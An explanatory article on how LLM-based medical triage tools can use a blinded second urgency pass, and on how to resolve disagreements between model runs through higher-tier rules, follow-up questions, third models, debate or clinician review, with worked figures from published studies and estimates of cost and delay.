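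WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the group with the tool, so the apparent benefit shows up only after adjustment. Some adjustment was necessary because one busy clinic contributed 1,088 patients to that group and only 401 to the other. A co-author told the reporter that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none, and makes a large one unlikely.

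In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in just 28.4% of cases. Penda did not add incentives for using the tool during the trial, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier study.

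These ratings don't prove that the alerts deserved to be red, because good advice can still be an unnecessary interruption. But they suggest that the clinicians Agweyu and colleagues studied were not mainly ignoring bad alerts. For a second urgency pass, the higher-of-two rule only decides what the tool recommends, and the calculation for the 1,000 patients assumes that everyone follows the recommendation.

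### A second look that lowers the tier

England's NHS 111 telephone service uses a second look for the opposite purpose, mainly to avoid unnecessary ambulances and hospital visits. Call handlers who are not clinicians work through questions on a screen, and the software recommends a level of care. Its recommendations have to be cautious because nobody can examine the caller and the questions leave little room for judgement. When it recommends an emergency department or a lower-priority ambulance, a nurse, paramedic or doctor sometimes speaks to the caller before the recommendation becomes final, and can confirm the tier, raise it or lower it.

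When such a re-check lowers a tier, it works like the agreement rule, since the patient goes to hospital only if the software and the clinician both recommend it. That rule caught only 32 of the 50 emergencies in the 1,000-patient example. Requiring a third model run to confirm every "emergency" would have a similar effect. If that run had 80% sensitivity and uncorrelated errors, adding it after the higher-of-two rule would reduce the number of emergencies caught from 48 to about 38, fewer than the first pass catches alone.

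Unlike a third run, a clinician can get new information. A caller can describe the pain again, answer a question that wasn't in the script, or walk across the room while the clinician listens to their breathing. Suppose, using invented rates for illustration, that such a call clears 70% of the false alarms and wrongly lowers 4% of the emergencies. The 181 false alarms from the higher-of-two rule would fall to 54, and the tool would still catch 46 emergencies. Both figures are better than those for the first pass alone, which raises 95 false alarms and catches 40 emergencies.

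If the clinician re-checking the invented patient asks about the sweating and hears that it began with the discomfort and hasn't stopped, the tier stays at "emergency". But if the clinician starts from the word "indigestion" and asks only about the meal, the re-check can reverse the second pass's judgement. A clinician whose job is to reduce ambulance use may also lean towards reassurance.

The re-check covers only patients whom the software has already rated urgent, so it can't find an emergency that the software rated "routine". A second pass that may only raise the tier covers the patients rated below urgent, so a service could sensibly use both. The service would then need to follow up the patients whose tier the clinician lowered, to find any emergencies among them.

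## Resolving disagreement, and the cost in time and computing

The higher-of-two rule settles every dispute as soon as both tiers are in. The alternatives try to avoid some of its false alarms, but all of them take longer. Suppose again that the first pass rates the 58-year-old with indigestion "routine" and the blinded second pass rates the same patient "emergency". The program has five main options (the times are rough estimates):

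| Option | Who decides | What they see | Time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the higher tier | A coded rule | The two tiers | Under a second | Needless hospital visits |
| Ask the patient a question | The second pass, run again | The case and one new fact | A minute or two | The patient doesn't reply, or no answer could change the tier |
| Call a third model | The third model | The case, with or without the earlier opinions | Seconds | It makes the same mistake |
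| Let the passes argue | The passes, or a model acting as judge | The case and each other's arguments | Half a minute | The more persuasive argument is wrong |
| Send it to a clinician | A nurse or doctor | Whatever the program shows them | Minutes to hours | The queue is long, or the clinician accepts the first pass's diagnosis |

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the passes disagree on about 187 patients if their errors are uncorrelated and about 94 if the correlation is 0.5. Only about one in twelve of these patients has an emergency, so anyone who settles the disagreements will usually be right to choose the lower tier and could easily make a habit of it.

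### What the patient hears in the meantime

The patient doesn't know that two model runs disagree. While the program waits for a third opinion, the 58-year-old may close the chat, take an antacid and go to bed. The program should therefore send safety advice as soon as the dispute arises, for example:

> We are still checking how urgent this is. Please don't drive or go to sleep yet. If you are sweating, short of breath or faint, or feel pressure in your chest, call an ambulance now. Don't wait for our answer.

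Clinicians should write these messages in advance for each type of complaint. If the first pass generates the message, it may suggest an antacid because the diagnosis from that pass was reflux.

Each dispute needs a deadline, after which the higher tier applies, because interim advice doesn't make a long delay safe. A patient can have a heart attack without any of the listed signs. If one of the two tiers is "emergency", a deadline of a minute or two is reasonable. A dispute between self-care and a routine appointment can wait until the next day.

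### Asking one more question

Asking a question is the only automatic option that adds information about the patient. A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change the urgency tier.

In the earlier calculation, the sweating raised the patient's chance of a heart attack from 0.8% to about 4%, and the threshold for sending the patient to hospital was about 1%. Suppose the program asks about chest pain, and that 20% of patients like this one who are having a heart attack would answer "no", compared with 70% of those who aren't. A "no" then multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, and the risk falls to about 1.1%. That is still above the threshold, and a "yes" would raise the risk, so the patient should go to hospital either way and the question would only cause a delay.

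Asking about the sweating could change the tier. If the patient had been carrying shopping upstairs and stopped sweating after a minute's rest, the risk would fall back towards 0.8%. But no model estimates risk accurately enough to tell 0.8% from 1%, so one reassuring answer is a weak reason to withdraw an "emergency". It is safer to use questions to settle disputes between the lower tiers, or to find a reason to raise a tier.

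The second pass should write the question, because the first pass would probably ask about reflux. If the patient doesn't reply before the deadline, the program should apply the higher tier rather than treat silence as a "no".

### Calling a third model

When the two passes assign different urgency tiers, a third model chooses between them. It can read the case alone or the case with both assessments. Including the assessments gives it the arguments for each tier but also exposes it to the first pass's reasoning.

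Even a blinded third run does worse on disputed cases than its overall accuracy suggests. In the earlier example, a single run missed 5% of the easy emergencies and 80% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Hard cases make up a fifth of all emergencies but nearly half of the disputed ones. A third run of the same kind would therefore miss 39% of the disputed emergencies. The higher-of-two rule would have caught all of them.

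A different model may do better, but it can still make some of the same errors as the others. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested a "jury" of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on 300 South African hospital cases. The jury graded 3,334 diagnoses, most of them written by other models, by averaging the three models' scores. The researchers compared the jury's scores with those of two-specialist panels on 330 of the diagnoses.

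An error counted as severe when the specialists considered a diagnosis dangerous for the patient (a safety score of 1 or 2 out of 5) and the evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The rates were 3.2% for o3, 5.3% for Claude, 7.4% for Gemini and 4.2% for the jury, so the jury did slightly worse than its best member. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and at least two models did on five of those. These numbers are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that models often choose the same wrong answer.

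The jury compares well with a second set of specialist panels, which had a severe error rate of 16.7%, but those panels graded only 30 diagnoses, and only some were dangerous. The jury also graded diagnoses rather than urgency, and its job was easier than a triage arbitrator's would be because its prompt included the specialists' own diagnoses and reasoning as the correct answer.

The jury made one of its errors on a stroke diagnosis that the specialists considered high-risk partly because of the patient's age, which the jury's prompt did not include. The third model in a triage tool could make a similar mistake if it arbitrates after reading only a summary of the dispute.

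Breast screening has used a third opinion for decades. In many European programmes, two readers examine every mammogram, and if they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests, a third reader or a small panel decides. This arbitration avoids many of the recalls that would happen if either reader alone could order one. But arbitrators also clear some women who turn out to have cancer, and they usually don't see mammograms that both readers passed as normal. Arbitration can take days because a short delay rarely matters for a slow-growing cancer, but a possible heart attack needs a decision much sooner.

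### Letting the passes argue

In a debate, each pass reads the other's answer and argues for its own, usually for a fixed number of rounds. The passes may end up agreeing, or a judge may choose between them. A debate can help when one pass has overlooked a fact; for example, the first pass may change its tier if the second points out the sweating.

But once the second pass has read the argument for reflux, it is no longer blinded, and that argument can bias it towards the wrong tier. The argument for reflux is easy to make, because the meal, the earlier episodes and the word "indigestion" all support it. The argument for "emergency" depends on a 4% risk and the harm a miss would cause. A judge looking for the best explanation of the symptoms could choose reflux and still give the wrong tier.

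The best-documented medical system of this kind is Tiered Agentic Oversight (TAO), which Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, modelled on hospital hierarchies. One model chooses which kinds of expertise a case needs, such as a nurse, a pharmacist or a heart specialist, and another assigns these roles to three levels. Language models play the roles. Each one gives a risk rating, a confidence score, its reasoning and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. The case moves up if

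(any agent at this level flags it, or the level's joint decision is to escalate) and the next level accepts it

The first half of the rule works like the higher-of-two rule, since a single agent can request escalation. The second half lets the next level refuse, which it did for 15% of escalations from the first level to the second and 30% from the second to the third. Kim, Jeong and colleagues don't report how many refusals were mistakes. The higher levels also read the lower levels' opinions, so they aren't independent checks.

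The system did best on a benchmark called Medical Triage, but the name is misleading for this purpose. Its 62 scenarios are about allocating scarce care, and an answer scores if it matches a given ethical principle, such as fairness. The scores, in percent, were:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 44.2 | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| One model with three worked examples | 53.0 | 55.2 | 60.1 |
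| Majority vote of five | 49.8 | 54.1 | 51.7 |
| Debate between five | 51.9 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| TAO | 57.9 | 62.0 | 62.2 |

Debate did no better overall than giving one model three worked examples. TAO's final decision-maker also receives worked examples, which may explain part of its lead. None of these scores measures how well a system recognises an emergency.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or rearranged, using a benchmark of unethical medical requests. Removing the first level lowered the safety score most, though that level had three agents and the top level only one. Using the strongest models at the first level and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse arrangement did worse. If this also holds for urgency, using a weaker model for the second pass and relying on a stronger arbitrator to correct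 it would be a poor way to save money. Allowing agents to discuss cases within and between levels raised the score only from 4.81 to 4.93 out of 5.

A developer who still wants a debate can limit the harm by using the same safeguards as for revealing the differential, including a rule that the debate may only raise the tier. With those limits, the debate mostly does the same thing as the higher-of-two rule, but more slowly.

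### Sending the dispute to a clinician

Clinicians could review only the conversations on which two models disagree, since they can't review every one. Zhou and Li (2026) simulated this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 messages that patients had sent to a health website. Models sorted each message into self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. If two models agreed, the simulation accepted their answer, and otherwise it sent the message to a human.

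Across five pairs of models, disagreements sent 32.0% to 42.7% of the messages to human review. Of the answers the simulation accepted, only 54% to 60% were right, and their reliability depended heavily on the tier:

| Tier that both models chose | How often it was right |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Routine visit | 54% to 63% |
| Review within 24 to 48 hours | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency | 45% to 56% |

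Most of the errors at the 24-to-48-hour tier were false alarms, but some were missed emergencies. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the number missed can be calculated from the published scores. The two models agreed on this tier for 57 messages. They were right about 15 and too cautious about 35, and the other seven were emergencies. The whole set contained only 26 emergencies, so the system would have accepted a dangerous delay for more than a quarter of them without any human seeing the message. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the expected number of missed emergencies would have been about five. The same calculation gives between seven and ten for the other pairs.

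Zhou and Li conclude that self-care answers might be safe to accept when the models agree, with regular audits, but that humans should review anything urgent even if the models agree. For the Claude and Llama pair, accepting only the agreed self-care answers would have produced one error in 47 but left 84% of the messages for humans, which removes most of the benefit.

The models were small, and stronger ones would probably agree on the correct tier more often. The researchers rather than clinicians set the correct tiers, and they selected messages to include more possible emergencies than usual. The simulation also assumed that the human reviewer is always right, so its overall scores are an upper limit.

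Human reviewers make mistakes. In a small test by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, six doctors averaged 51.8% on 20 of the resource-allocation scenarios. Doctors' feedback raised TAO's score from 8 correct answers to 12 without making any correct answers wrong, but 20 scenarios are too few to show how reliably feedback helps.

The information shown to the reviewer also matters. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested Google's g-AMIE, which interviews patients but may not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. After the interview, it writes a note with a differential diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

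Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message in 93.3% of them, sometimes after editing it, and a review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Their edits did not improve the differential diagnosis in 93.3% of the scenarios, including 21.7% where they made it worse. Independent physicians approved of the reviewing physician's final decision in only half of the scenarios.

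The reviewing physicians didn't know whether a human or g-AMIE had interviewed the patient, but they did see the finished differential, so theirs was not a blinded second judgement. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The pain was in the transcript, but a reviewer could find it only by reading closely after seeing a note that seemed to explain everything. The reviewers also said the system gave them too little flexibility to escalate care or contact the patient directly.

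To make the review an independent check on urgency, the program could have the clinician commit to a tier before seeing either pass's answer. Staff and time are the main obstacles. If each of the 187 disputes in the 1,000-patient example took five minutes, a clinician would spend almost 16 hours on them. With a correlation of 0.5, the total would be about eight hours. A nurse who is free immediately can resolve the invented patient's dispute safely, but if the wait is an hour, the patient would be sent to hospital at the deadline, before anyone had looked at the dispute.

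A clinician can also watch the conversation live. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports on 100 patients who chatted with Google's AMIE before visiting a clinic in Boston. Under the published protocol, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician followed each chat by video call and shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat badly upset the patient or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

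No chat required a safety stop, but with 100 patients the true rate could still be as high as 3%. More importantly, these patients had booked appointments for non-emergency complaints and chatted up to five days before the visit. The study therefore shows that supervised interviews are feasible for such patients, but not that AMIE or its supervisors would recognise an emergency. It also needed one physician per conversation, which few services could afford.

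### Running the passes together or in turn

Blinding the urgency pass to the diagnostic pass can make the system faster as well as more independent. The program can run both passes at the same time, whereas an urgency pass that uses the differential has to wait for it.

As an example, suppose the instructions and the case total 3,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The first pass writes 1,500 tokens and the second writes 300. Each run takes one second to start, then writes 100 tokens a second. Reading costs $3 per million tokens and writing costs $15. A third run is the same size as the second pass. A debate has four turns of 400 tokens each, and each turn rereads the case and everything written so far.

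| Arrangement | Wait | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 16 s | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3.2 cents |
| Second pass after the first | 20 s | 6,000 | 1,800 | 4.5 cents |
| Both at once | 16 s | 6,000 | 1,800 | 4.5 cents |
| Both at once, then a third run | 20 s | 9,000 | 2,100 | 5.9 cents |
| Both at once, then a debate | 36 s | 27,600 | 3,400 | 13.4 cents |

Under these assumptions, the second pass raises the computing cost by 43% and adds no delay. It finishes after four seconds, and if it returns "emergency", the first pass cannot lower that rating under the higher-of-two rule. The program can therefore tell the patient to go to hospital 12 seconds before the differential is ready.

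If the passes run one after the other, the program can skip the second when the first returns "emergency". In the 1,000-patient example, this saves 135 runs, or about $1.80 in total, but the other 865 patients wait four seconds longer. Running both passes at once seems better.

Systems with many agents cost far more than this. On one sample from the resource-allocation benchmark, Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that a single model took 2.1 seconds, while TAO took 22.7 seconds and cost 21 times as much. TAO still cost only 0.29 cents because the model was cheap.

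Computing is a small part of the total cost. A second pass on all 1,000 patients would cost about $13.50, while the 43 to 86 extra false alarms from the higher-of-two rule would each use an emergency department visit. The more serious burdens of resolving a dispute are the clinician's time and the delay for a patient who may be having a heart attack.

### Running the second pass only on some cases

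A service with millions of users may still want to save money by running the second pass for only some cases. Running it only when the first pass reports low confidence works badly, because the first pass can be confident and wrong. If the first pass has discounted the sweating and assigns reflux a 95% probability, the program will skip the check that could have caught the mistake.

Suppose the first pass misses ten emergencies and is confident about seven of them, and the second pass catches half of the missed emergencies it reviews. It catches five if it runs on every case, but only one or two if it runs just on the uncertain cases, because it then reviews only three of the ten. Those three may also be the easiest to catch, but the second pass still never reviews the other seven.

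A model's confidence also doesn't measure how much danger a patient is in. A model can be confident that a patient is in danger, or in a harmless diagnosis that doesn't rule danger out. Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that TAO's final agent was more confident in the cases flagged for human oversight than in the other cases. It had rated many of the flagged cases as high or critical risk.

It is safer to choose patients for the second pass using facts that the first pass didn't produce, such as age, long-term illnesses, medicines, measurements, or a complaint that the patient ticked on a form. A rule could run the second pass for everyone over 50 and everyone with diabetes or pain between the neck and the navel. This rule would include the invented patient whatever the first pass concluded.

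Any selection rule will exclude some emergencies. The developer can estimate how many by running the second pass on a random sample of the excluded cases and following up with those patients. If the second pass costs only about a cent, as in the example above, running it on every case is simpler.

### When the second pass is late

A model run can stall or fail, so the program needs a time limit and a rule for when it expires. The program can proceed with the first pass's answer or hold it until the second pass finishes.

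Answering without waiting for the urgency check keeps the conversation moving, but the patient gets advice based on only one of the two passes. If this happens at random in 2% of cases, the service loses about 2% of the check's benefit. But long transcripts take longer to process, and people with several illnesses may produce more of them, so the check could fail most often for the patients who need it most. Holding the answer until the check finishes avoids this, but the patient may give up and leave without advice.

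Amigo, a company that builds conversational agents for healthcare, describes in the March 2026 version of *Safety Triage* a separate model that checks every turn of a conversation for signs of suicide risk, domestic violence or a bad reaction to a medicine. It reads the last ten turns by default and returns a level of concern from 0 to 3, where 3 means immediate escalation. The check runs in parallel with the agent, and if it exceeds the time limit, the agent replies without it. Because the check covers only these three dangers, it might not react to indigestion with sweating.

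By September 2026, Amigo's documentation described a different architecture, one that "does not depend on a separate semantic monitoring or regulatory-triage service" (*Runtime Safety*). The agent assesses safety as part of its normal reasoning, and no independent subsystem makes up for missing escalation instructions. Some separate checks remain on voice calls, but they only record their results and can't change the call.

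Both pages are from Amigo's documentation, and the newer one seems to refer to the kind of service that the older one describes. But neither page states that one design replaced the other in the same product, and *Runtime Safety* gives no reason for the architecture, so the pages aren't evidence that separate checks work badly. Amigo tells its customers to plan what the agent should do when no operator is available, a problem that could arise with any dispute sent to a human. Its suggested options include a callback, an emergency instruction and a limited refusal.

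Other developers have handled the time problem differently. In g-AMIE, a separate agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if needed. Vedadi and colleagues limited it to three attempts per turn to keep the conversation fast, and raters still found possible advice in 10% of the consultations. They also describe Hippocratic AI's Polaris, in which a dedicated safety agent monitors the dialogue alongside other specialist models, and Alan's chat agent Mo, which excludes high-risk conversations and requires a general practitioner to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

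For urgency, the program can send part of its answer while it waits for a late pass. It can send an "emergency" from either pass immediately, because the missing answer couldn't lower it. If the first pass has answered "routine" and the second is late, the program can send the interim safety advice, hold back the reassurance and retry the second pass. With the timings above, it could give up on the second pass after eight seconds, restart it, and have an answer after 12, before the first pass has finished. If the retry fails too, the program should offer the patient a clinician, or give a more urgent default tier if no clinician is free.
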